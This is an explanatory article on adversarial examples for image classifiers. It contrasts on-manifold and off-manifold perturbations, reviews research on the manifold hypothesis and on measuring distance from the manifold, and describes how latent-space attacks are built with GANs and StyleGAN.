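# On-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples, and why attacks confined to a generator's images look more natural

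## What do on-manifold and off-manifold mean?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong even though its true label is clear to people. Most of the research concerns images. For example, a classifier may correctly label a scanned handwritten 8, drawn in white strokes on a black background, but label two altered copies as 3. In one copy, grey speckle covers both the strokes and the background. In the other, the background is still completely black, but one stroke is thicker, as if the writer had pressed harder. Anyone who can read digits sees an 8 in both copies.

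Researchers call the speckled copy off-manifold and the thickened copy on-manifold, and many think people find on-manifold examples more natural. The usual reason, given in *Attribute-Guided Encryption with Facial Texture Masking* (Lau, Liu and Chellappa, 2023), is that such images come from a model that has learned what real images look like. Testing the claim requires definitions of both "manifold" and "natural", since the literature uses each word in several senses.

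A classifier f takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. The image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. A pixel-space attack changes these numbers directly. The attacker searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the classifier's error when added to the image, while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε, called the norm budget. A common version limits the change to each pixel. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses ε = 0.3 on small greyscale images, so no pixel can change by more than 30% of the range from black to white.

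The budget is a substitute for asking a person to label the altered image. If the image stays close enough to a labelled original, the attacker can assume that the original's label still holds.

### The manifold hypothesis

A scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) points out that drawing pixel values at random would practically never produce a recognisable picture. Real images are also connected to one another, in that deforming one slightly in the right way produces another real-looking image. The manifold hypothesis combines these two observations. In its simplest form, it holds that real data of a given kind lie on a smooth surface, the manifold, whose dimension d is smaller than the number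 D of pixel values, and usually far smaller. At any point on the manifold, a tangent direction runs along the surface and a normal direction leads straight off it.

In EMNIST, a public collection of scanned characters, certain background pixels have the same value in every scan. Changing one of those pixels, even slightly, creates an image that the collection's scanning process never produces. Stutz and colleagues say that such an image has probability zero under the data distribution and must lie some distance from the manifold. The speckled 8 is off-manifold for this reason. Thickening a stroke leaves those pixels unchanged and gives a scan that another writer could have produced.

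The dimension d can be estimated from the spacing between images. On a low-dimensional surface, an image's twentieth-nearest neighbour is much farther away than its nearest, while in a high-dimensional space the two are almost equally far away. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a method of this kind in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They estimated the dimension of MNIST, an older set of scanned digits, at 7 to 13, and that of ImageNet, a large set of photographs with 150,528 numbers in each image, at 26 to 43. When they checked the method on artificial pictures of dogs in which only ten numbers could vary, the estimate settled at around ten.

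These figures are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the estimator. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 6,742 scans of the digit 1. Seven gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave about 85, which is still far below 784.

There is more doubt about the word "manifold" than about the low dimension. Pope and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis controversial, and Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, argue that it has the wrong name. A manifold must have the same dimension everywhere and must not branch, so the letter Y is one-dimensional but not a manifold. They say most real data have branches and regions of different dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) also cites evidence from Brown and colleagues (2023) that images of different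 classes tend to occupy disconnected sets, each with its own dimension.

The distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold still holds, because it only requires real images to form a thin set that an altered image can stay on or leave. That set doesn't have to be a single, perfectly smooth surface, so "manifold" is best read here as a loose name for it.

### Generators and latent codes

Nobody can write down the set of all real photographs. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, note that researchers can rarely observe the geometry of realistic data. The exception is synthetic data, such as dSprites, one of the paper's datasets. It consists of 4,096-pixel pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts, and a computer draws each shape from four known quantities: size, rotation and two coordinates of position. The manifold of hearts is therefore four-dimensional.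 For photographs and scans, the manifold is unknown, so researchers who want on-manifold examples usually substitute a generator for it.

A generator is a neural network, written G, that turns a short list of numbers into an image. Training adjusts it until its outputs resemble a collection of real images. The set of all images it can output is the learned manifold. If the input list has k numbers, this set has at most k dimensions, however many pixels each image has. Pope and colleagues relied on this limit when they made their artificial dog images.

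The short list of numbers is the latent code, written z. Each generator has a prior, a probability distribution from which codes are drawn. Often the entries are independent and follow a bell curve around zero. A latent-space attack changes z, and the generator produces the image G(z) from the changed code. The attack's norm budget, written η, limits the change to the code, as ε limits the change to the pixels in a pixel-space attack. An attacker who wants to start from a particular real image must first find a code that reproduces it, a step called inversion.

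Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, train a generator against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) Some GANs take a class label y along with the code, so a user can request a 7 or a woman's face. A plain GAN has no network that maps images back to codes, so inversion requires searching for the code.

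A variational autoencoder (VAE) contains such a network. Its encoder maps an image to a code, and its decoder, which is the generator, maps the code back to an image. The VAE is trained to reconstruct images accurately while keeping their codes close to the prior. Stutz and colleagues combined the two designs in a VAE-GAN, which adds a discriminator to the encoder and decoder. They trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class, with codes of ten numbers.

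Diffusion models are trained to remove noise of varying strength that has been added to real images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes noise over many small steps. Latent diffusion models run this process on compressed codes, and a decoder then converts the final code into pixels. "Latent" can therefore refer to the compressed code or to the starting noise, and attacks differ in which they alter. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for instance, alters the compressed code of a pretrained diffusion model's autoencoder and doesn't run the full denoising process.

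### Two definitions and a hard case

The definition that Stutz and colleagues give starts from an image x with label y. A perturbed version x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

Here p is the true data distribution, and p(y | x̃) is the probability that an image like x̃ has the label y. The inequality means that the original label is still the most probable one, even though the classifier gets x̃ wrong. This condition is needed because moving along the manifold can change what an image shows. For example, a 5 can gradually turn into a 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" is correct.

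The formula requires x̃ to lie on the manifold only implicitly, through p(y | x̃), because a conditional probability has no definite value for an image that the data distribution never produces. A speckled 8 therefore fails the definition even if it is clearly an 8. Nobody can compute p for real images, so Stutz and colleagues use a generator trained on only one class and assume that its outputs belong to that class, an assumption that can fail.

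Lau and colleagues instead classify examples by where the attacker searched. They call an example off-manifold if the attacker searched over pixels, x + δ, and on-manifold if the attacker searched over codes, G(z + λ), where λ is the change to the code. This definition is convenient, but it labels every pixel-space attack off-manifold without measuring whether the attack really leaves the set of real images.

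"Unrestricted adversarial example" is a related term with a different meaning. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) define it using a set O of images that look realistic to people and an oracle o that returns the label people would give. An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O with o(x) ≠ f(x). The definition does not involve an original image, a norm budget or a manifold.

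On-manifold and unrestricted adversarial examples overlap. A thickened 8 that looks like a real scan and fools the classifier is both. If an 8 fools the classifier because of speckle too faint to bother anyone, it is unrestricted, since Song and colleagues include small perturbations in O, but it is off-manifold because its background pixels have changed. A sloppy scan can be on-manifold without being unrestricted. Suppose most scans that look like a certain scrawl are 4s, but people can't say which digit the scrawl is. It can satisfy the probability definition even though the human oracle gives it no label.

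*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) later defined the unrestricted class differently. It requires an original image that the classifier labels correctly and a transformation that isn't defined by a norm budget in pixel space. These requirements exclude both the speckled 8 and images generated from scratch. Attacks with a budget on the latent code still count, on the grounds that such a budget lets the pixels change by any amount.

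It can be hard to say whether a recoloured photograph is on-manifold. Suppose that turning the white wall behind a portrait green makes the classifier err. The change is far too large for an ordinary pixel budget, but the picture may well look natural. Fazlija and colleagues observe that a wall looks natural in many colours, while a person or the sky looks natural in only a few. The picture is therefore a good candidate for an unrestricted example. Jones and Lanners use background colour as their example of a change that turns one natural image into another, which suggests that the picture is on-manifold. But a real green wall would reflect a little green light onto the sitter's cheek, and software that recolours only the wall leaves the cheek unchanged. Strictly, then, no camera would have recorded this picture, even if no viewer would notice. There is also no reason to expect it to lie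 exactly on any learned manifold, because no generator was used to make it.

### Three sets that share a name

As the portrait shows, it matters which set an author means. The true image manifold is the set that real images lie on or near. The learned manifold is the set of all images a given generator can output, from any code. It contains a smaller set of images that the generator produces with high probability because their codes are typical of the prior.

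A trained generator never matches the true manifold exactly. It can produce images that lie outside the manifold. Stutz and colleagues, for example, made adversarial letters with their VAE-GANs and say that one of them, an irregular "A", is strictly speaking not part of the true manifold. A generator can also miss real images. Inverting an ordinary photograph often returns only a near match, because no code reproduces the photograph exactly. Koulakis and Seibold use separate notation for the true manifold and the set of images the generator can produce. They measure the gap as a Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. One poorly matched region is enough to make this distance large. It can't be computed for photographs, because their true manifold is unknown.

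All outputs and probable outputs differ because G accepts any code. It produces an image even for a code with every entry at 50, but training hardly ever uses such codes, so it does little to shape the resulting images. Stutz and colleagues guard against this by keeping all ten entries of the code between −2 and 2. This restriction is mild, since a code drawn from the standard normal prior falls within these limits about 63% of the time.

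Papers often treat these sets as the same. Song and colleagues equate the realistic images O with their generator's outputs, but state that this holds only for an "ideal" generator. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training* (2021) states an "exact manifold assumption", that some generator has a code for every image. This assumption is weak because it only requires that such a generator exist. It does not imply that the generator an attacker has trained has a code for every image.

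*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) changed the data to make the assumption true. It trained a StyleGAN, a type of GAN known for detailed images, on ten broad classes of ImageNet, fitted a latent code to each photograph, and replaced the photograph with the image generated from that code. The true and learned manifolds coincide for the resulting dataset, but only because it contains generated images instead of photographs.

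*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses "manifold" for the generator's output set, and argues that this set is too restrictive to search. Its method adds the difference between two generated images to the original, so the result need not lie on the learned manifold or the true one. In most papers, then, "on-manifold" means "on the learned manifold", and what that implies about how natural an image looks depends on how good the generator is.

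### Four meanings of "natural"

Lau and colleagues want changes to a face that are either "natural" or "imperceptible", and they assign the first goal to the latent-space part of their method and the second to the pixel-space part. Their wording already treats these as different properties. Four are worth keeping apart:

- *Legibility*: people assign the image its intended label.
- *Realism*: people shown the image alone take it for a real one.
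- *Imperceptibility*: people do not rate the image as modified more often than they do real images.
- *Similarity*: people judge the image close to the original from which it was made.

Realism and imperceptibility are the easiest to confuse. Fazlija and colleagues ask people how modified an image seems, and they accept an attack as imperceptible if its average rating is within a set tolerance (0.2 in their study) of the average for unaltered images from the same source. Many ImageNet photographs are old, with low resolution and uneven light, and viewers may find genuine ones odd. Because the test compares images with their source, an altered image that shares those flaws can pass and still fall short of what people expect of a good photograph. In work on norm budgets, "imperceptible" instead describes a perturbation too small to see.

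An image can have some of these properties and lack others. Song and colleagues used a GAN to draw digits from scratch that would fool two classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. The digits were mostly legible. A majority of the crowd workers who saw each digit gave it the intended label in 86.6% of cases for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The digits were much less realistic. When annotators saw one next to a genuine scan, they picked out the synthetic digit 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, although comparing two images side by side is easier than judging one alone. Similarity to an original can't be assessed here, because the digits were drawn from scratch.

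The two 8s from the beginning are both legible. Stutz and colleagues found that pixel-space examples usually change the image less than on-manifold ones do, measured by pixel differences, so the speckled 8 may well be numerically closer to the original scan. But no scan in the collection has a speckled background. Participants in an experiment could therefore choose the speckled 8 when asked which copy is closer to the original, but the thickened one when asked which is a real scan.

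## Do ordinary adversarial examples leave the image manifold?

A pixel-space attack can leave the set of real images, but it doesn't necessarily do so. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, concluded that no study had provided sufficient evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. In the same year, Stutz and colleagues directly measured the distance between adversarial examples and the manifold.

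### Measuring the distance

Stutz and colleagues first made a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, drawn at 28 by 28 pixels. A program uses six random numbers to shift, shear, scale and rotate each letter. For any altered letter, a computer can then search for the closest image that the program could have drawn.

Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on these letters and ran a pixel-space attack, stopping as soon as the predicted label changed. For each adversarial example x̃, they kept the original's letter and font and searched for the six numbers that produce the image closest to x̃. This image is the projection, π(x̃), and its distance from x̃ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

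Across 4,377 adversarial examples, the projection was almost always the original test image x. The distance to the manifold therefore nearly equalled the size of the perturbation:

‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖ ≈ ‖x̃ − x‖ = ‖δ‖

This also gives the perturbation's direction. Suppose an attack moved a letter 3 units along the manifold, by rotating it slightly, and 4 units at a right angle to the manifold. By Pythagoras, the perturbation would have length 5, but the resulting image would be only 4 units from the manifold, where the nearest point is the rotated letter. Stutz and colleagues found that the distance to the manifold was almost equal to the perturbation's length, so the perturbations must leave the manifold at nearly a right angle.

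The search held the font fixed, and a letter in another font might be closer, so the distance it found is an upper limit on the distance to the full set of letters. But a change of font seems unlikely to reproduce scattered noise.

EMNIST, a collection of scanned characters, has no known generating program, so Stutz and colleagues approximated its manifold locally. For each adversarial example, they used the flat space through the original image and the adversarial example's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. In 3,837 examples, the distance to this space again matched the size of the perturbation. Examples from a latent-space attack lay closer to it.

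This estimate puts the original scan on the manifold by construction, which might exaggerate the contrast. Stutz and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with the flat space centred on the neighbours' average, so that an unaltered scan could also lie some distance from it. The pixel-space examples were still clearly farther away than the unaltered scans.

### Why the exit is almost at a right angle

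The number of dimensions partly explains this result. A random perturbation spreads its squared length evenly over all 784 dimensions, so if the manifold has six dimensions, on average only 6/784 of the squared length runs along it. The part perpendicular to the manifold then has 99.6% of the perturbation's length, or about 97% with the 50-dimensional estimate for EMNIST. Random noise would therefore also leave the manifold at almost a right angle. The measurement shows that ordinary adversarial examples are off the manifold, but not that classifiers are especially weak in directions perpendicular to it.

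Stutz and colleagues offer a separate argument for such a weakness. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the loss (the measure of error used in training) rises fastest. Assume that the expected loss g is constant on the manifold near x, as it roughly is when a classifier does well on both training and test images. For a nearby manifold point x′, g(x′) − g(x) = 0, so by the mean value theorem some point ξ between x and x′ satisfies

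⟨∇g(ξ), x′ − x⟩ = 0.

As x′ approaches x, the direction from x to x′ becomes a tangent direction, and ∇g(ξ) becomes ∇g(x). The gradient at x is therefore perpendicular to every tangent direction, so an attacker who follows it leaves the manifold at a right angle. But the assumption fails if the classifier makes errors on the manifold close to x.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a more general form of the dimension argument. They call the number of pixel dimensions minus the manifold's dimension the codimension; *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) calls it the ambient-intrinsic dimension gap. The points within a small distance of the manifold form a thin tube with as many dimensions as the whole pixel space. A classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong at many points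 in the tube, and every extra normal direction gives an attacker another way to reach them. Pope and colleagues' estimates imply at least 771 normal directions for MNIST and more than 150,000 for ImageNet.

Training does little to prevent errors in these directions. For example, a pixel might be black, with value 0, in every training scan. In a simple network with a separate weight for each pixel, training adjusts each weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so the black pixel's weight keeps its random starting value unless training also shrinks all weights. The weight has no effect on real scans, but an attacker can exploit it by brightening the pixel.

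Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that some classification algorithms are less sensitive to codimension than others, so a classifier's vulnerability doesn't depend only on the geometry of the data. The large number of untrained directions also doesn't explain why the nearest error is so close.

### One attack, steered on and off the manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, ran the same attack restricted to directions either tangent or normal to the image manifold. They used MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels).

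They estimated the manifold with autoencoders, which, like VAEs, have an encoder and a decoder. They encoded each image, slightly changed one entry of its code at a time, and recorded how the reconstruction changed. These changes span a flat approximation to the manifold around the image.

Shamir and colleagues used projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient and keeps the total perturbation within a limit. For the on-manifold version, they projected each step onto the flat approximation. For the off-manifold version, they subtracted that projection from each step. They also ran the attack without either restriction and measured how much of the perturbation lay along the manifold.

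| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated manifold dimension / pixel dimensions | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3,072 | 3,584 / 150,528 |
| Length of unrestricted perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Same ratio expected for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Distance needed on the manifold, relative to the unrestricted attack | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Distance needed off the manifold, relative to the unrestricted attack | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

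An attack restricted to directions normal to the image manifold needed a perturbation almost as small as an unrestricted attack did, while an attack confined to the manifold needed one roughly four to six times as large.

This is less striking when compared with random directions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the unrestricted perturbation ran along the manifold more than a random one would. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the attack favoured directions normal to the manifold more than a random perturbation would. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because even a linear classifier can classify its images.

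The extra distance has much the same explanation. An attacker confined to the manifold can use only the on-manifold part of the gradient. If a classifier's scores change linearly near an image, the distance needed therefore grows by the ratio in the table's second row, which is 3.68, 5.59 and 5.5. The measured distances increased by similar factors of 3.64, 6.23 and 5.70, so the two measurements largely reflect the same fact. A gradient pointing in a random direction would also have made the on-manifold distance about five to seven times as long.

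The on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations also looked different. When an unrestricted attack turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part of the perturbation darkened strokes that close the 8's loops. An attack confined to the manifold turned a plane into a bird by colouring the plane and shortening its wings, while the off-manifold attack left faint noise around the plane. These are the authors' interpretations of selected examples, with the perturbations amplified for display. They acknowledge that the on-manifold changes on ImageNet were too small to see in the image itself.

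### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues also explain why the nearest error is so close. The real images are like a sheet of paper floating halfway up a box, with some patches of cats and others of guacamole. The classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from one to the other. They argue that this surface lies almost flat against the paper, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than forming vertical walls between the patches.

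On their account, training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary first moves quickly towards the paper, which they call clinging. It then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The dimples can stay shallow because training makes the classifier's confidence change steeply in the vertical direction.

To get a cat image classified as guacamole, the attacker only has to push it down through the nearby decision boundary. The push is roughly perpendicular to the direction in which real guacamole images lie, so it doesn't make the picture greener or mushier. It makes small changes to many pixels, which look like noise.

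The model also accounts for an odd result by Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They altered images until a classifier gave each the wrong label, then trained a second classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. The second classifier still did well on ordinary images. In the paper-and-box picture, an altered cat sits below the original boundary and is labeled "guacamole", while altered guacamole sits above it and is labeled "cat". A boundary that separates these images by label runs close to the original, so it also gives ordinary cats the right label.

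The evidence for the two phases is weaker. Shamir and colleagues show them clearly in toy problems, where the data lie on a line in a plane or on a plane in three dimensions. On CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell early in training and then stopped falling. But they note that this distance was already small before training began, so clinging explains less of the boundary's closeness to the images. They also leave open why a perturbation made for one classifier often fools another.

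The estimated manifold also reproduces images imprecisely. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. Judging by the reported attack distances, that is about 2, 26 and 260 times the length of a typical unrestricted perturbation, so the original image was much farther from its reconstruction than from the adversarial example. The experiment therefore can't show how far an adversarial image is from the true manifold, though it can still compare directions if the manifold's orientation is similar at the image and at its reconstruction.

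### Errors on the manifold

Errors on the manifold can also lie close to correctly classified inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a synthetic problem in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. They proved that, for any classifier with a given error rate, the average distance from a point to the nearest error can't exceed a certain limit. The networks they trained came close to this limit.

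On a high-dimensional sphere, a typical point is close to any set that covers even a small fraction of the surface. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface, and the errors form a single round cap, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from the other points on average. In 500 dimensions, the average point is only about a tenth of a radius from the cap. By comparison, two random points are about 1.4 radii apart.

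A sphere has only one normal direction at each point, so codimension has almost no effect here. Errors are close because the manifold itself has a high dimension. On a sphere of about 40 dimensions, near the top of the estimates for ImageNet, the average distance to a cap covering 1% of the surface is more than a third of the radius. The effect may be much weaker for images if the low estimates of their dimension are right.

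*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports higher attack rates for approximate on-manifold examples than for off-manifold ones, which appears to contradict the view that leaving the manifold is easier. The on-manifold examples came from a latent-space attack that used VAEs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and StyleGAN for ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers after each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

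| Dataset | Pixel budget ε | Latent budget η | Accuracy after pixel-space attack | Accuracy after latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.1 | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.1 | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.02 | 0.00% | 0.26% |

The latent-space attack was stronger only on the two CIFAR datasets. Even there the comparison is doubtful, because a latent budget of 0.1 and a pixel budget of 8/255 limit changes in different spaces. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets based on the quality of the generated images.

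They also say that their CIFAR-10 VAE was not good enough and that small changes to its codes produced blurred pictures. A classifier trained on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones even without an attack. Since they don't report accuracy on unattacked reconstructions, it is unclear how many of the errors came from the blur.

Their other experiment is more convincing, because it uses no generator and gives both attacks the same pixel budget. For each class, they computed the directions in which the training images vary most and those in which they vary least. On CIFAR-10, an attack limited to the 500 directions of greatest variation cut accuracy to 12%, while one limited to the 500 directions of least variation cut it to 22%. An attack free to use all 3,072 directions cut it to about 5%.

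These figures suggest that directions of large variation are more effective than the same number of directions of small variation. But comparing 500 directions with 500 removes the main advantage of off-manifold attacks, which is having far more directions to choose from. When Shamir and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, the off-manifold attack had 2,944 directions and the on-manifold attack had 128.

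The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. On MNIST and ImageNet, the ratios that Shamir and colleagues measured also imply that a manifold direction is more useful to an attacker than an average one. On CIFAR-10, the two papers do conflict. They used different classifiers and different estimates of the manifold. The estimate with 500 directions is loose, because a flat space with that many dimensions contains many patterns that are not photographs.

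Xiao and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a point. If the data fill only a flat subspace, the model assigns zero probability to points outside it, so an unrestricted attack can raise the loss without limit. An on-manifold attack raises the loss by a finite amount that grows with the subspace's dimension. In this respect, their theory supports the view that the most damaging directions lead off the manifold.

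### When the true label can be recomputed

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided both blurry generated images and doubtful labels by making images of squiggles. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the classifier's task is to detect whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a latent code into 100 points, draws the curve through them and checks for a crossing, so it can recompute the correct label after any change to the latent code.

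A classifier trained on 66 million squiggles reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. A pixel-space attack that is very hard to see cut this to 12.86%. Attacks on the latent code never cut accuracy below 94.8% at any of the nine budgets tested, the largest of which was 256 times the smallest.

Larger latent budgets worked less well. They often added or removed a crossing, which made the "wrong" answer correct, or they made the curve easier to classify. Kindermans and Staats tried a wide range of budgets, so a badly chosen budget probably doesn't explain why the latent-space attack was weak.

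The errors that remained on the manifold were also more understandable, because they tended to be closer than ordinary squiggles to the point where the true label changes, and many look ambiguous to a person. The pixel-space errors occurred on easy and hard squiggles alike.

Kindermans and Staats also tested the off-manifold explanation by adding random noise to the training images, so that the classifier also learned from slightly speckled curves. The same pixel-space attack then left accuracy at 92.84%. When they doubled the resolution, quadrupling the number of pixels while still drawing each curve from 100 points, classifiers trained without noise became more vulnerable to pixel-space attacks. The strongest latent-space attack left accuracy at 98.62%. The dimension argument predicts this pattern, because the extra pixels add normal directions but no new ways for a curve to vary.

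Gilmer et al. and Stutz et al. both found errors on the manifold, though Stutz et al. had some difficulty finding them. Kindermans and Staats point out that both groups put the classes on separate manifolds, so neither could measure how close an error was to a real change of label. The amount of training data also differs greatly. Stutz et al. trained on at most 40,000 images, and a squiggle classifier trained on about 33,000 reached only 89.35% accuracy, which leaves many more ordinary mistakes for an on-manifold attack to find.

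The question is still hardest to answer for photographs. Kindermans and Staats note that lenses distort images differently and that compression adds artifacts. A faint perturbation might therefore resemble one that a real camera and file format could produce.

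## How is an adversarial example found in a generator's latent space?

An attacker who starts from a real image x, such as a scanned 8, first inverts it to get a code z. The attacker then changes the code slightly, generates a new image and checks how the classifier labels it. If the label is still 8, the attacker tries another code, usually one close to z.

Most published attacks follow this scheme or a close variant. They differ in how they choose the next code and how they try to keep the picture looking like an 8.

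### The optimisation problem

Stutz and colleagues write the pixel-space and latent-space searches in the same form. In both, the attacker maximises the loss L, which rises as the classifier f gives the true label y less probability. The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest change to any single number in a list.

| | Pixel-space attack | Latent-space attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The pixels, by δ | The code, by λ |
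| Quantity to maximise | L(f(x + δ), y) | L(f(G(z + λ)), y) |
| Limit on the change | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | ‖λ‖∞ ≤ η |
| Limit on the result | Every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1 | Every entry of z + λ lies between −2 and 2 |

The limit η on changes to the latent code restricts an attack to changes that the generator can produce, whereas the pixel limit ε permits any noise pattern that is small enough. Stutz and colleagues argue that a norm limit is therefore much more meaningful on latent codes than on pixels.

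Their value of η was 0.3. If each entry of a code follows a standard bell curve, the codes of two random images from the same generator differ by about 1.1 per entry on average, so a budget of 0.3 is roughly a quarter of the usual difference. This budget doesn't directly limit how much the pixels change. *SCA* (2024), a paper on a diffusion-model attack, reports that even small changes to a latent can significantly change the final image. The same η can also have different effects in two generators, because each learns its own code.

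Each entry of the code must also stay between −2 and 2, which keeps the code typical of the prior. An entry that starts at 1.9 can rise by only 0.1, even though η would allow 0.3.

Other attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier:

minimise ‖z̃ − z‖ subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ y.

Here z̃ is the new code. This version doesn't limit how far z̃ can be from the original, so the search determines the distance. If the classifier is hard to fool near the original, the search continues farther away, where the generator may produce a different digit.

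### Searching with GANs

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) solve the minimum-distance problem without gradients. They train a GAN on unlabelled images, then train a second network, the inverter, to map images back to codes. The search draws random codes near the inverter's code for x, generates an image from each and runs the classifier on it. If no label changes, the search widens the range and draws again. Once some codes change the label, it keeps the one closest to the inverter's code for x.

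This search needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works on classifiers that have no gradient, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. But it is slow. Zhao and colleagues, in their illustrative examples, widened the range by 0.01 at a time and drew 5,000 codes at each step. Against LeNet, a small neural network for reading digits, the average successful code was 1.61 away from the original. Reaching that distance in steps of 0.01 would take about 160 rounds and 800,000 queries. They also describe a search that was about four times as fast, which starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it.

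The generator and the preference for nearby codes keep the image plausible, but neither guarantees that the correct label stays the same. The GAN was trained on all the digits together, so a path through its codes can lead from one digit to another. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes preserve the class, and that this sometimes fails. The changes they list that made a classifier relabel photographs of churches as towers include turning a tree into a tower, and in that case the new label is arguably right.

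Stutz and colleagues address this problem by using a separate generator for each class. The attacker has to know an image's true label to choose the right generator. Ten generators are manageable for digits, but the 1,000 needed for ImageNet would be a burden.

They also use gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels can be passed back through the generator to give a gradient with respect to the code:

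∇_z L = J_G(z)ᵀ ∇_x L.

The matrix J_G(z) gives how much each pixel changes as each entry of the code changes. At each step, the attacker moves the code in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then brings it back within the limits if necessary. Stutz and colleagues ran 40 steps from each of five starting points, which takes far fewer evaluations than random sampling. But the attack requires access to the classifier's internals.

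### Starting without an original image

Song and colleagues skip inversion. The attacker asks a class-conditional GAN for a 7, say, draws a random code z⁰ and searches from there. The search minimises a sum of three terms, where a and b are weights:

−log f(y_target | G(z, y_source)) + a · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − η, 0) − b · log c(y_source | G(z, y_source)).

The first term pushes the classifier f towards a chosen wrong label, y_target. The middle term is a soft limit on how far each of the m entries of the code can move. An entry can move by up to η without penalty, and the penalty grows steadily beyond that. Since there is no original image to resemble, the limit serves mainly to produce variety. Song and colleagues warn that without it, the search might end at the same image every time for a given class.

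The last term is meant to keep the image in its intended class, y_source. It penalises any image that a second classifier, c, trained as part of the GAN, does not assign to that class. If the attacker wants a 7 that f classifies as a 1, c must still classify it as a 7. This only helps if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Song and colleagues hypothesise that they do, and rely on human labels for the final check.

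In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) say that this method lowers image quality by requiring two classifiers to disagree, and that small changes to the code can cause large or unrealistic changes in the picture.

Song and colleagues also tried adding trainable noise to the generated image, changing each pixel by at most a small, fixed amount. Because the noise comes from outside the generator, the result generally leaves the learned manifold. Their formula for this version includes the ordinary pixel-space attack as a special case. Suppose the "generator" is only a numbered list of test images and the code is an image's number. If the penalty for changing the number is infinite and c has no weight, the attacker can only add noise to a test image. The "learned manifold" is then a set of isolated images, and every useful change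 leaves it.

### Coarse and fine controls in StyleGAN

Poursaeed and colleagues get more control over the edit by using StyleGAN, which converts the code z into style values and feeds them to each of its layers, along with random noise. Changing the style values has relatively coarse effects, such as altering the pose or colour scheme, or even inserting or removing objects. Changing the noise affects small details. The effect also depends on the layer, since the early layers work at low resolution and set the broad layout.

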